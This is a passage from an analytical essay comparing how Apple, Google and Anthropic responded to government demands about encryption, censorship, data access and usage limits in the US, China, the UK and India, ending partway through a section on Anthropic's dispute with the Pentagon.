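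The exchange also left open what Apple would do if China demanded the tool the FBI wanted. The Justice Department complained that Apple had offered no evidence that losing in California would make it give in elsewhere, but the department had no evidence that Apple would give in if Apple won. The department's examples showed that Apple would make some changes to sell phones in China, but none involved Apple writing software to defeat its own security.

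### No ruling in California, a win in New York

Pym had scheduled a hearing for 22 March. According to the Clearinghouse, the government asked for a delay the day before because an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone, and on 28 March it announced that it had gained access. The next day Pym (2016), in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, withdrew her original order and denied both sides' motions as moot, without ruling on any of the arguments. The government's success also undercut its claim that only Apple could help, although nobody had shown that claim to be false when the government made it.

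A month earlier, a Brooklyn judge had ruled on similar questions when the government wanted Apple to unlock the iPhone of Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine case. Magistrate judge Orenstein (2016), in *Memorandum and Order*, denied the request on 29 February. He rejected the idea that the All Writs Act empowers a court to grant any relief that no law prohibits, and noted that Congress had considered legislation to achieve the same result but had not adopted it. He found that none of the three factors from 1977 favoured the government. According to ZwillGen's *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016), a summary by a law firm that represented Apple, he saw the question as whether the All Writs Act settled such disputes at all, including future ones, rather than whether the government should be able to make Apple unlock one device. He also disagreed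 with the government's claim that Apple objected for public relations and not out of conscience.

The decision helped Apple in court, but the case makes Apple's record harder to explain. Feng's phone ran iOS 7, which Apple could already unlock. Apple first told the agents that it could and would unlock the phone if a court ordered it to, as it had at least 70 times before, and it supplied technical wording for the order. In October 2015 Orenstein declined to sign the order without hearing from Apple, and asked the company whether the law allowed such an order. Apple contested the government's legal authority only after that. By February 2016 it had objected to every such order it had received since.

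The Justice Department (2015) told the judge that Apple had "repeatedly assisted law enforcement officers in federal criminal cases" by extracting data from locked phones. A rule against building new capabilities cannot explain why Apple stopped helping, because it needed nothing new to open Feng's phone. The better defence is that Apple obeyed orders it took to be lawful until a judge asked whether they were. Apple could hold that view consistently, but it is a different principle from the one it put first in California. It would also no longer have justified refusing if a higher court had ruled for the government.

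The government appealed on 7 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist in the Execution of*, but dropped the case in April, before any higher court ruled, after someone gave it Feng's passcode.

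## What Google and Apple accepted in China

During the San Bernardino case, the Justice Department accused Apple of making special accommodations for China, but Apple made its largest concession there in 2018, two years after the case ended. Google agreed in 2006 to censor its search results in China, stopped in 2010, and later worked on a new censored search engine that it never launched.

### Google's censored search engine

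From 2000 Google offered an unfiltered Chinese-language search engine that ran on servers outside China. In the autumn of 2002 people inside China suddenly could not reach it. Schrage (2006), in *Testimony of Google Inc*, told two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives that the company then had to choose between its commitment to free speech and entering the market under Chinese law. Google stayed out, and users largely regained access within about two weeks.

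The service remained poor, however. By the time Elliot Schrage, a Google vice-president, testified, people in China could not reach Google.com about 10% of the time and could almost never reach Google News. Pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's market share had risen from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's had fallen below 30%.

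Google blamed the filters that Chinese internet providers ran on traffic crossing the border. Servers inside China would avoid those filters, but Google needed a licence to operate there, and licence holders had to remove links to content that Chinese law prohibited. The rules on cloud services later became a similar condition of doing business for Apple.

Google launched the filtered site, Google.cn, in January 2006 and defended it the same week. McLaughlin (2006) wrote in *Google in China* that "filtering our search results clearly compromises our mission," but argued that offering no search at all to a fifth of the world's population would compromise it far more. Schrage estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2% of searches in China, and said it would be "disingenuous" to claim that Google did not care about a huge market where its competitors were already active.

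Google attached conditions to what it had accepted. It kept the unfiltered Chinese version of Google.com running alongside the new site, and it told users when it had removed results from Google.cn. According to Radio Free Asia's *Google Follows Chinese Rules* (2006), Google wrote in a notice at the bottom of the page that it was leaving out some results "to comply with local laws and regulations". Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* noted that Google gave no further details, so users could not tell what was missing. In a statement to a congressional human rights group, Google (2006) conceded that this was not "a tremendous advance in transparency". Still, users could tell from the notice when it was worth trying the unfiltered site.

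Google also decided not to host Gmail or its blogging service, Blogger, in China. Schrage explained that data may fall under the law of the country where a company stores it. Radio Free Asia recalled the case of Shi Tao, whose personal details Yahoo had handed over the year before. A court jailed him for ten years for emailing an overseas human rights organisation about official attitudes to memorials for the Tiananmen crackdown. If Google stored no email in China, the police could not order its Chinese office to produce any.

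Google did not apply this safeguard to search. It promised to keep out of China "any services, like email, that involve personal or confidential data", but people also reveal sensitive information in their searches, such as their worries and political interests. Google.cn was one of the few services that the company hosted in China.

### One removal policy for every country

Schrage told Congress that Google had "a consistent global policy" for content that a government considers illegal. When a court order or legal notice arrived, Google removed the item only from that country's version of its search engine, such as Google.fr in France, and told users there that it had removed something. Google.cn worked the same way.

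This rule is better than one that merely fits past decisions, because it forbids Google from removing a page worldwide to satisfy one government, or from removing a page secretly. Google had also applied it in France, Germany and the United States before launching the Chinese site.

Google applied one procedure everywhere, but China differed in how the company learned what to remove. In the policy that Schrage described, Google acted on a court order or legal notice about particular content. In China, as he acknowledged, the state required "self-censorship", which implies that Google itself had to judge what the authorities would object to. Such a firm is likely to remove too much, because it risks its licence by leaving up something forbidden and risks little by taking down something harmless. McLaughlin admitted that the situation in China was "far different" from that in the other countries.

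### The withdrawal of 2010

In December 2009 Google discovered that attackers operating from China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property, as it reported in *A new approach to China* on 12 January 2010. The attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed that they mainly wanted to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They got into two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was created, but not the text of any email. Google also found that outsiders had been routinely reading the accounts of dozens of other human rights advocates in China, Europe and the United States, probably by tricking them into giving up their passwords or by infecting their computers.

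Google said that these attacks, together with China's efforts over the previous year to further limit free speech online, had led it to decide to stop censoring Google.cn. It said it would ask the Chinese government whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine there. In March, Google (2010) reported that the government had told it self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement". Google stopped filtering and redirected visitors from Google.cn to its Hong Kong site, which offered uncensored results in the simplified Chinese script used on the mainland.

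It is not obvious why the attack should have changed Google's view of censorship. Refusing to filter search results would not protect activists' passwords, and the Chinese demand to filter was the same one Google had accepted four years earlier. Google's 2006 safeguards could not have prevented the attack, because storing email abroad only put it beyond the reach of Chinese legal orders, and the attackers did not use one.

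Google said it had accepted censorship on conditions. In 2006 Schrage had said that Google would monitor new laws and "other restrictions on our services" and would reconsider if it could not achieve its objectives, a promise Google repeated in its January post. Since 2006 the authorities had blocked YouTube, Blogger and Google Docs, which made the claim that cooperation would gradually widen access to information look weaker. Because Google had announced the condition in advance, its reversal is consistent with the reasons it had given. But it had set no threshold, so nobody could have predicted from the promise when Google would leave.

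Google's refusal also fell short of a full withdrawal from China. It kept its research staff there and intended to keep selling advertising. Google refused to do the censoring itself but accepted that the government might still filter traffic between Hong Kong and the mainland, as it had done with Google.com before 2006.

In June, according to PBS, Chinese officials told Google that the automatic redirect was unacceptable and that it would lose its licence if it continued. Google replaced the redirect with a page on Google.cn containing a link to the Hong Kong site. David Drummond, its chief legal officer, called this "consistent with our commitment not to self censor and, we believe, with local law", as Campaign Asia reported. China renewed the licence in July (eWeek's *Google License Approved by Chinese Government*). The two sides agreed on a change that required one extra click from users,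 because Google would not filter its results and the government would not allow a site in China that sent users to Hong Kong automatically.

### Dragonfly

In 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was working on a censored search engine for China, codenamed Dragonfly. Google planned to launch it first as an Android app (SiliconANGLE's *Google has abandoned Project Dragonfly, the censored search engine for China*, 2019). The search engine would have censored topics including human rights, democracy and peaceful protests (ITPro's *Google’s secret Project Dragonfly finally 'terminated'*).

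Google shelved the project that December, according to City AM's *Google terminates Project Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China*. Some employees doubted that work had stopped and reported about 900 changes to the project's code between December and the following February, but Google called their suspicions "wholly inaccurate speculation" (TechSpot (2019)). In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice-president, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly, but he did not explicitly rule out building tools for China in the future (BuzzFeed News, *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated*).

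Dragonfly did not literally break Google's 2010 statement that it would no longer censor results on Google.cn, but it is much harder to reconcile with the reasons Google gave. If Google left because China was restricting speech more tightly and because someone in China was spying on activists, it should have been able to explain what had improved before it returned. When Google launched Google.cn in 2006, it published its reasons that week and defended them before Congress, but the public learned about Dragonfly from a leak.

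It is also unclear whether principle ended the project. ITPro linked the decision to months of criticism from inside and outside the company. Bhatia said Google had "no plans to launch Search in China," but Google could later change its plans without contradicting him.

### How Apple moved Chinese iCloud accounts

Google could keep email out of China in 2006 because no law required it to store users' data there. A 2017 law required cloud services to store Chinese customers' data in China, so Apple had to accept the Chinese rules or stop offering iCloud to those customers.

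Apple said that it had "advocated against iCloud being subject to these laws" but had been "ultimately unsuccessful". According to a Reuters report in Arab News, it decided that discontinuing iCloud would give Chinese customers a worse experience and less privacy and security. The effect on privacy and security depends on what customers would have done instead. Some would have kept their data only on their phones, where it would have been safer from the police, and others would have moved it to a Chinese service.

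Apple made the change in stages:

1. In July 2017 it agreed with Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), the state-owned company, to build a data centre in Guizhou province for $1 billion.
2. On 10 January 2018 it announced that GCBD would take over iCloud for mainland accounts, as Caixin Global reported.
3. On 28 February it made the switch and began storing the encryption keys for those accounts in China.
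4. By July GCBD had moved the data onto servers run by China Telecom, another state-owned firm (MacRumors (2018)).

Apple sent customers emails and phone alerts before the switch. Customers could agree to the new terms, stop using iCloud, or change the country on their account if they were able to. More than 99.9% of current users had accepted the terms by late February. The rules did not apply to accounts in Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan.

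The companies that stored the data were not necessarily able to read it. Apple said that it alone would control the keys and that its Chinese partner, GCBD, would not. Some outlets, including 9to5Mac (2018), reported that Apple was handing the keys to GCBD. Apple repeated its denial in 2021. The contract does give GCBD a larger role than storing data, though. Under the 2018 terms, Apple and GCBD had "the right to access your data stored on its servers", according to a translation in *Apple Turns Over China iCloud Services to State-Owned Data Firm*, published by That's. Under the current agreement, *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions*, GCBD provides the service and Apple supports it. A right to access data is of little use without the keys, so GCBD's practical power depends on whether Apple alone controls them, as it says.

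### What the Chinese police could reach

In *Apple in China*, published on Cryptography Engineering before the change was complete, Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green proposed a simple test of who controls the keys. If you destroy your phone and forget your password, and the company can still restore your data, it holds the keys. By this test, Apple held the keys to most iCloud data worldwide, including the backups that iPhones make by default.

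The main exception Green identified was iCloud Keychain, which stores passwords. Apple keeps the Keychain keys in a hardware security module, a physical device that erases a customer's keys after too many wrong passcode guesses. Apple itself cannot bypass this limit. Green reasoned that if Chinese customers still had Keychain, then either the state could not read some of their data or Apple had secretly weakened the device. He thought the second was unlikely but blamed Apple's vague explanations for leaving the question open.

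The current GCBD terms also contain a clause on the optional Advanced Data Protection setting. On paper, a Chinese customer can use it to keep both Apple and the police from reading most of an account, including backups and photos. Customers who keep the default settings, as most software users do, don't get this protection.

Moving the keys mattered most to those customers. Between mid-2013 and mid-2017, while the keys were in the United States, Apple received 176 requests for account data from China and handed over no customer content. The 74% compliance rate that the Justice Department cited was for requests about phones. Over the same period, Apple supplied content for 2,366 of 8,475 US government requests. After the move, Chinese police could rely on their own warrants, which they can issue and carry out without a court's approval. Jeremy Daum, a lawyer at Yale, told Reuters that even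 very early in an investigation the police have "broad powers to collect evidence".

Apple kept some limits. It would reject bulk data requests, count Chinese requests in its published reports and use separate keys for Chinese accounts, so that China could not order it to decrypt anyone else's data. Amnesty International recommended at the time that Apple leave iCloud off by default in China, but Apple apparently did not do so. It declined to tell Reuters whether it would consider making the service opt-in. Apple's account of the law does not explain why it could not have made iCloud opt-in, because the rules governed where cloud data went and who ran the service, and did not require every customer to use it.

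### What the New York Times reported in 2021

In May 2021 the New York Times published an investigation based on internal Apple documents and interviews with current and former employees and security experts. According to *Apple's unholy compromises in China* (Hackett, 2021), the investigation reported that Chinese state employees handled the computers that stored customers' data, and that Apple had given GCBD legal ownership of the data. The Times described the ownership transfer as "a legal shield from American law", which might otherwise have stopped Apple from handing data to the Chinese government.

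The most serious claim was that China would not allow the devices Apple normally used to protect the keys, which were industry-standard hardware security modules made by the French company Thales. Apple instead built its own device from an old version of iOS and inexpensive Apple TV hardware. Hackett considered whether China distrusted the French modules as insecure, found them too secure to break into, or simply wanted to avoid foreign technology. The Times leaned towards the second explanation, and Hackett noted that researchers regard China as a haven for hackers who specialise in breaking into Apple's software.

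Apple said that it had "never compromised the security of our users or their data" in China or elsewhere (Pollack and Kern, 2021, *Data from Apple's Chinese customers held by state-owned company*). A spokesman added that Apple still controlled the encryption keys and that its encryption was more advanced in China than in other countries (9to5Mac, 2021).

Both accounts could be partly right. The Times described an opportunity for the state to read customers' data, but the reports on its investigation do not mention any case in which the state used it. An outsider would have to test Apple's device, not just read a list of its components, to tell whether it was weaker than the French one. But the parties agreed that Apple had built a different system for China. Even if that system was better, as Apple said, the difference is hard to reconcile with Craig Federighi's sworn statement in 2016 that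 Apple used the same security protocols everywhere, and with the company's similar promise to Chinese customers in 2018.

### Apps and AirDrop

Apple already controls which apps iPhone users in each country can install from its App Store, so it can remove an app for a government without building anything new. Amnesty noted that by early 2018 Apple had removed VPN apps, which help people get around state filters, and blocked its own Apple News app in China. In 2020 Apple removed more than 30,000 apps from the Chinese store, 90% of them games, according to the Qimai Research Institute.

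The Times found that tens of thousands of apps had disappeared over several years, and that Apple's managers sometimes blocked apps without an order because they thought the apps might attract criticism from the authorities. The paper also reported that Apple had fired an employee in California for approving an app from Guo Wengui, an exiled billionaire who used it to accuse the Communist Party of corruption. Apple denied that the firing was related to the app, and the employee sued.

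In April 2024 Apple removed the messaging apps WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram from its Chinese store, along with the social network Threads. Apple said that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had ordered it to remove apps on national security grounds, and that it had to follow local law even when it disagreed. In November 2025 Apple removed Blued and Finka, two gay dating apps, on the same regulator's order.

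These removals also reduced the protection that Apple's other limits could give, even though Apple had not changed the encryption of its own products. A Chinese customer worried about iCloud could once have installed an encrypted messenger made by another company, but after 2024 the best-known ones were not available from the Chinese store.

AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby phones, posed a different problem for censors because no server carries the files. Protesters in China had used it to pass leaflets to strangers. In November 2022 Apple updated Chinese iPhones so that users could receive files from everyone for only ten minutes before the setting went back to contacts only. Apple described the limit as a way to reduce unwanted files and extended it to the rest of the world the following month.

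Apple did not say that China had asked for the AirDrop time limit, so the change may not have been compelled. The timing and the choice of country make official pressure plausible, but strangers do send unwanted images by AirDrop, and users everywhere can benefit from a time limit. The worldwide release does not settle the question. A feature that works the same way everywhere is easier to defend, so Apple would have had a reason to extend the limit even if it had begun as a concession.

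### Obeying local law and never building a backdoor

Apple has made separate claims about obeying local law and about backdoors. In 2018 it told Reuters that its values do not change from country to country but that it is subject to each country's laws. It has also denied ever building a backdoor, first in the San Bernardino case and then more broadly in January 2018, when it announced, in a statement Green quoted, that "no backdoors will be created into any of our systems".

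| Apple's claim | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It has never built a backdoor into iOS (2016) | The phone's operating system | iCloud, and anything built since |
| It will create no backdoors in any of its systems (2018) | iCloud as well as the phone | Orders to decrypt data with keys Apple already holds |
| It alone controls the Chinese keys (2018 and 2021) | Which company can use the keys | Which government can give that company orders |
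| It is subject to each country's laws (2018) | Any valid legal demand | What Apple would do if a law required a backdoor |

Apple's statements about the past can all be true, because it already holds the keys to most iCloud data and does not need to build a secret way in when the police present an order. 9to5Mac reported critics' reply that Apple had promised no back door while leaving the front door available to the government. Amnesty called the promise "admirable" but "meaningless" if the police could get data decrypted simply by saying they needed it for a criminal investigation. Amnesty is right about a dissident who uses iCloud's default settings, but the promise gives more protection to someone who keeps everything on the phone, because a back door in iOS would expose that person too.

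The claims can conflict as rules for the future. China's Cyber Security Law requires network operators to give the police "technical support and assistance", and an official could read that phrase as covering software that unlocks phones. Apple would then have to build the software, break the law or leave China. It has not said which it would do.

Apple's rule of obeying the law also protects customers less in China than in the United States, even if Apple applies it the same way in both countries. In California, Apple could refuse to write the software for the FBI and still claim to respect the law, because it could argue before a judge that the order was unlawful. Amnesty found that GCBD would have few if any workable ways to challenge a Chinese request.

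Neither claim accounts for apps that Apple blocked before anyone ordered it to. If the Times was right about those apps, Apple went beyond the law to avoid a dispute, much as Google did when it had to guess which search results would offend the authorities.

### Limiting products and limiting changes

Google mainly limited which products it offered in China, and Apple limited which changes it would make to the products it sold there. Google's limit is easier for outsiders to check, because anyone could see whether it offered email on its Chinese site, while nobody outside Apple can inspect the key-storage devices in Guizhou. Google's limit also did not depend on the company resisting police demands, since it had no stored email in China to hand over.

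Apple would have found that kind of limit harder to adopt. An iPhone holds its owner's messages, photos and location with or without iCloud, and Apple sold the phones to work with its cloud services. It could still have sold them in China without iCloud, since customers were free to opt out. Whether that would have served customers better is part of the wider argument over staying or leaving.

Leaving would also have cost Apple far more than it cost Google. Google was losing ground to Baidu before it launched its Chinese site. Apple made more than $40 billion, almost 15% of its sales, in Greater China in its 2020 financial year, according to Pollack and Kern, and it manufactured many of its products there. It is therefore hard to say whether Google had firmer principles or less to lose by leaving. Dragonfly is some evidence for the second explanation, because Google spent time and money on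 returning once it thought it might be able to.

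## Apple's answers to the United Kingdom and India

Since February 2025, new customers in the United Kingdom have been unable to turn on Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that prevents Apple from reading users' backups, photos and notes. The British government had secretly ordered Apple to keep a way to access its users' data, and Apple stopped offering the setting there instead of building one. Apple's iCloud terms for China include a clause on the setting. Late in 2025, India ordered Apple to install a state security app on iPhones, and Apple reportedly refused.

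### The notice of January 2025

British authorities could already use warrants to get iCloud backups that Apple could decrypt. To protect national security and tackle crime, the government wanted the same access to the data of customers who had turned on Advanced Data Protection, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice does not authorise surveillance of anyone. The authorities still need a warrant. A firm that objects can ask the minister to review the notice and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance powers.

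The text of the notice is still secret, so outsiders know its terms only from leaks and court papers. The Washington Post broke the story on 7 February. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the tribunal's first public judgment in the dispute, summarised the article. According to the Post, the notice demanded a "blanket capability" to view fully encrypted material. The newspaper expected Apple to stop offering encrypted storage in the United Kingdom, but said this would not satisfy the British demand for access in other countries.

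Court documents seen by Computer Weekly described a notice that covered several categories of iCloud data and required Apple to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable". That description may not match the notice's actual text. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that the tribunal had told the government to agree "assumed facts" with Apple, so that judges could hear legal arguments in public without anyone confirming the true facts.

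Police forces say this kind of encryption hampers work on crimes including child sexual abuse, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*. If Apple cannot read what it stores, any check for illegal images has to run on the customer's own device before the files are encrypted. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it the next year after criticism. It never released the system, so the episode does not contradict its claim never to have built a backdoor, but for a time Apple was prepared to inspect files on its customers' phones without a government order.

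### What British customers lost

Later in February, Apple announced that new users in the United Kingdom could no longer turn on the setting. The withdrawal affected ten categories of data: device backups, iCloud Drive, photos, notes, reminders, Safari bookmarks, Siri Shortcuts, voice memos, Wallet passes and Freeform, a drawing app. Fifteen other categories stayed end-to-end encrypted by default, including health records and the passwords in iCloud Keychain. iMessage and FaceTime did too.

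| Whose data | Before February 2025 | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| British customers on default settings, ten categories | Apple could decrypt it | Apple can decrypt it, and the customer cannot opt out |
| British customers who had turned the setting on, ten categories | Apple could not decrypt it | Apple still cannot, but said they would have to turn the setting off to keep using iCloud |
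| All British customers, fifteen default categories | Only the customer could decrypt it | No change |
| Customers in other countries | The customer could choose | No change |

Apple could already decrypt most British backups because their owners had left the setting off. The withdrawal took away customers' ability to prevent this. Apple could not remotely switch the setting off for people who already had it on, so The Record overstated the change when it wrote that Apple withdrew it for British users "entirely". In November 2026 Keenan and Basri still described the setting as unavailable only to those who had not activated it before the withdrawal. Apple may therefore have remained unable to decrypt data in some British accounts well after the period it gave their owners to turn the setting off.

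The copy of the message key in iCloud Backup still weakens Apple's assurance about iMessage. A new British customer can now keep that copy from Apple only by turning off iCloud Backup, and even then the person they are messaging may have left theirs on.

### American pressure and a narrower notice

Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress on 25 February that she shared their "grave concern" about any country making Apple build a backdoor into Americans' data. Two days later, Donald Trump told The Spectator that the British demand was the kind of thing "you hear about with China". The same day, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the US vice-president, JD Vance, that "we wouldn't want to reach across US citizens and we don't".

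Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Andy Biggs had warned Gabbard that Apple does not write different encryption software for different markets, so access for the British authorities could expose Americans as well (CyberScoop's *UK abandons Apple backdoor demand after US diplomatic pressure*). Apple had made much the same argument about the FBI and a single model of iPhone. That argument does not apply to the withdrawal, because Apple created a national version of iCloud for the United Kingdom by leaving out a feature, which required no change to anyone else's encryption.

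Apple also went to the tribunal. The Home Office wanted the existence of the case kept secret, but Singh and Johnson rejected that in April. On 20 July the Financial Times quoted a British official saying the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced on X that the United Kingdom had "agreed to drop its mandate" for a backdoor.

CyberScoop reported her announcement as the end of the demand, but she mentioned only a backdoor that would have opened the encrypted data "of American citizens". In September the Home Office issued a new order that applied only to British users, the Financial Times reported on 1 October. Two senior British officials told the paper that the US administration was no longer pressing London to rescind the order.

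On 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's case because of a "change in circumstances", after Apple and the Home Office agreed that it should not go ahead. Apple did not explain why it agreed, and said only that it was "gravely disappointed" and still could not offer the setting to British customers. Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, told Computer Weekly that Apple may have thought it was unlikely to win against an order limited to the United Kingdom.

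American pressure therefore appears to have preserved the part of Apple's position that protected Americans. Apple's refusal to build a backdoor may also have mattered, since it left the Home Office without the worldwide access it wanted, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

### Apple's second case

In July 2026 Apple began a new claim, which the Financial Times reported. On 4 August Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case against the notices, said the tribunal had told it about Apple's complaint. The tribunal held a hearing on 17 September, mainly about whether the government still had to admit that a notice existed.

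The government said it could "neither confirm nor deny" this. Keenan and Basri point out that the policy protects secrets only if officials apply it every time, because a government that denies only false reports reveals which ones are true. On 19 November Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) ruled against the Home Office. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to The Times and the Financial Times. Two American legislators wrote to the tribunal that the government had also let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice-president but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

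The judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice but did not publish its content or decide whether the notice was lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson responded that Apple "has been helping the police and intelligence agencies" for several years, in accordance with the law (The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*). The spokesperson could be referring only to Apple handing over data it already holds, which Apple has never denied doing.

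Stanciuc reports that the tribunal can decide two of Apple's five grounds of challenge entirely in public. One is whether the power to issue notices covers interception outside the United Kingdom. The other is whether the government can use that power to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

The ground about interception abroad seems odd if the current notice covers only British users, but it could still matter if Apple keeps their data on servers in another country or if the new notice is wider than the press reported. The ground about security bears directly on the withdrawal. If Apple wins on it, the Home Office could still ask for whatever Apple can decrypt, but it might have no power to stop Apple from offering a setting that leaves Apple unable to decrypt anything.

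### Refusal or compliance?

Computer Weekly wrote that Apple withdrew the setting "rather than comply" with the order, but The Record wrote that Apple "effectively complied" by withdrawing it. Both outlets follow the case closely, and neither account is obviously wrong.

Distinguishing the two British notices resolves part of the disagreement. The January 2025 notice reportedly demanded access to the encrypted data of users anywhere in the world. Apple gave the British authorities no data from users abroad, so it refused most of that demand and conceded the British part. The September 2025 notice reportedly covered only British users. Apple could already decrypt the backups of every new British customer, so its earlier withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection met nearly all of what the new notice seems to require. Between the two notices, Apple's conduct stayed the same while the government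 reduced its demand to roughly what Apple had already conceded.

Withdrawing the setting may not fully meet the British demand, however. The data of a customer who turned the setting on before February 2025 and never turned it off is still out of the government's reach. It is also unclear whether "British users" means people with British accounts or British citizens wherever they live, and a citizen with an account in another country could still use the setting. If the notice also covers data that Apple encrypts end-to-end by default, such as passwords, Apple has made no concession on that data.

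Even where the British authorities got what they asked for, withdrawing Advanced Data Protection affected users differently than a backdoor would have. Apple built no tool that a thief could steal or another government could demand. Customers can also see that the setting is missing, so a journalist in London can keep sensitive notes somewhere else. A firm that obeys a technical capability notice is not allowed to reveal it, so if Apple had secretly weakened the feature, people would have kept relying on a setting that no longer protected them.

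Apple's withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection from the United Kingdom can be called compliance because of its results. If the police get a warrant for someone who opened an iCloud account in Manchester in 2026, they can read that person's backups, just as they could have if Apple had built a way round the encryption for British accounts. New British customers who are not suspects also lose protection against hackers, although Apple's announcement cited the rise in data breaches as a reason for wanting to offer the setting.

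An earlier dispute shows why it matters what a firm chooses to withdraw. When the British government demanded that Apple weaken the encryption of iMessage, Apple said it would pull iMessage and FaceTime out of the country rather than comply. The government quietly backed down, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s willingness to stand up to governments is notably absent in China*. Ministers would have had to explain to voters why their messages had stopped working. Withdrawing Advanced Data Protection put no comparable pressure on them, because few people lose a service they use every day when an optional setting disappears. It also removed the setting that had kept the police from reading the backups.

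On balance, Apple seems to have refused to build the capability but given up the protection. It kept to the rule it had defended in California, to hand over what it has and build nothing new. But that rule does not stop a firm from arranging to have more to hand over. Apple can drop an encryption option in one country after another without breaking the rule, and each time the authorities there will be able to read more.

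Apple's second lawsuit, filed nine months after its first case ended, is some evidence that the company does not regard the matter as settled. Still, a lawsuit costs Apple far less than leaving the British market or defying the notice would.

### India's undeletable app

In late 2025 India's government ordered Apple to preinstall a state security app on iPhones and prevent users from deleting it. The government presented the app as a way to recover lost and stolen phones. 9to5Mac objected that the app would also let the state track every phone.

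According to 9to5Mac, Apple refused outright. The government first dropped the requirement that users be unable to delete the app, and shortly afterwards the requirement to preinstall it. 9to5Mac credited the reversal to Apple's refusal, which is plausible but hard to confirm, since the government may also have been responding to criticism at home. The article is an opinion column, and elsewhere it states as fact that Apple gave up its Chinese encryption keys, which Apple denies.

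The app would have been a new capability in the sense used here, and the Indian iPhone would have become a national version. The app would also have been a backdoor if it could bypass the phone's security. An app that only blocks a stolen handset does not, but a state that controls an app on every phone and can update it might later add functions that do. The ban on deleting the app is the more troubling part because it takes away the user's only defence against such a change.

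Apple's rule against building new means of access would explain its refusal to install the app, but its stated policy of following local law would not. 9to5Mac notes that when Apple gives in to a government, it often says that it "complies with the law in each of the countries in which it operates". Under that policy, Apple should have installed the app unless it believed the order was unlawful. Apple argued before a judge in California that an order was unlawful, but 9to5Mac mentions no legal challenge in India. If the report of the refusal is right, Apple was willing, at least for a few days, to put its objection to the software ahead of its promise to follow local law.

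9to5Mac sees a double standard. In its view, Apple resisted in the United States because it trusted the courts, in the United Kingdom because it could threaten to withdraw services, and in India because it expected the government to back down. Apple did not resist in China. If that is the whole explanation, Apple's refusals depend on its prediction of who will back down rather than on principle.

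The demands differed, though. The Chinese ones on 9to5Mac's list required Apple to remove apps, limit AirDrop, and move data and keys, but none required it to install a state's own software on the phone. Apple could therefore consistently accept those demands and refuse India's app. A Chinese order to preinstall a similar app would be a much better test of whether Apple applies a double standard.

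Apple also had much less at stake in India than in China. A 9to5Mac column argues that if China threw Apple out, the company would lose one of its largest markets and could not manufacture its products at all. Apple has been moving some iPhone assembly to India, partly to reduce its dependence on China, so a serious quarrel with India would have hurt its plans, but it could still have made phones elsewhere. One reader commenting on the column pointed out that many of the components for Indian assembly still come from China. The Chinese government would also lose a great deal of manufacturing revenue if Apple left, so Apple may have more room to resist in China than it has used.

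The Indian government withdrew its order within days, before Apple had to choose between installing the app, breaking Indian law and leaving the country. The episode therefore does not show how much Apple would have given up.

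## Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unlike Apple in India, Anthropic was penalised for its refusal. On 24 February 2026 the Pentagon gave the company three days to accept a contract term, and when Anthropic refused, the government excluded it from defence work. Two federal courts have since reviewed that penalty and reached opposite results on largely the same facts. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out those facts, most of which are undisputed.

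### A government version of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security work and supplied through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov is a national version in the sense used here.

Anthropic limits the commercial Claude by training it to follow human values and intentions, running safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov kept only some of these protections. Its monitoring safeguard gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Its usage policy was also looser, and let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence, and carry out offensive cyber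 operations (breaking into or disrupting an opponent's computers).

The policy always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person making the decision.

Lin mentioned no threat behind the looser terms, so they do not count as compelled modifications. However, they show how much Anthropic would change for a military customer before anyone pressured it. The Pentagon did not treat the two prohibitions as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

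### The two limits that Anthropic kept

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and its subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Hegseth made the same demand in a January 2026 memorandum, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

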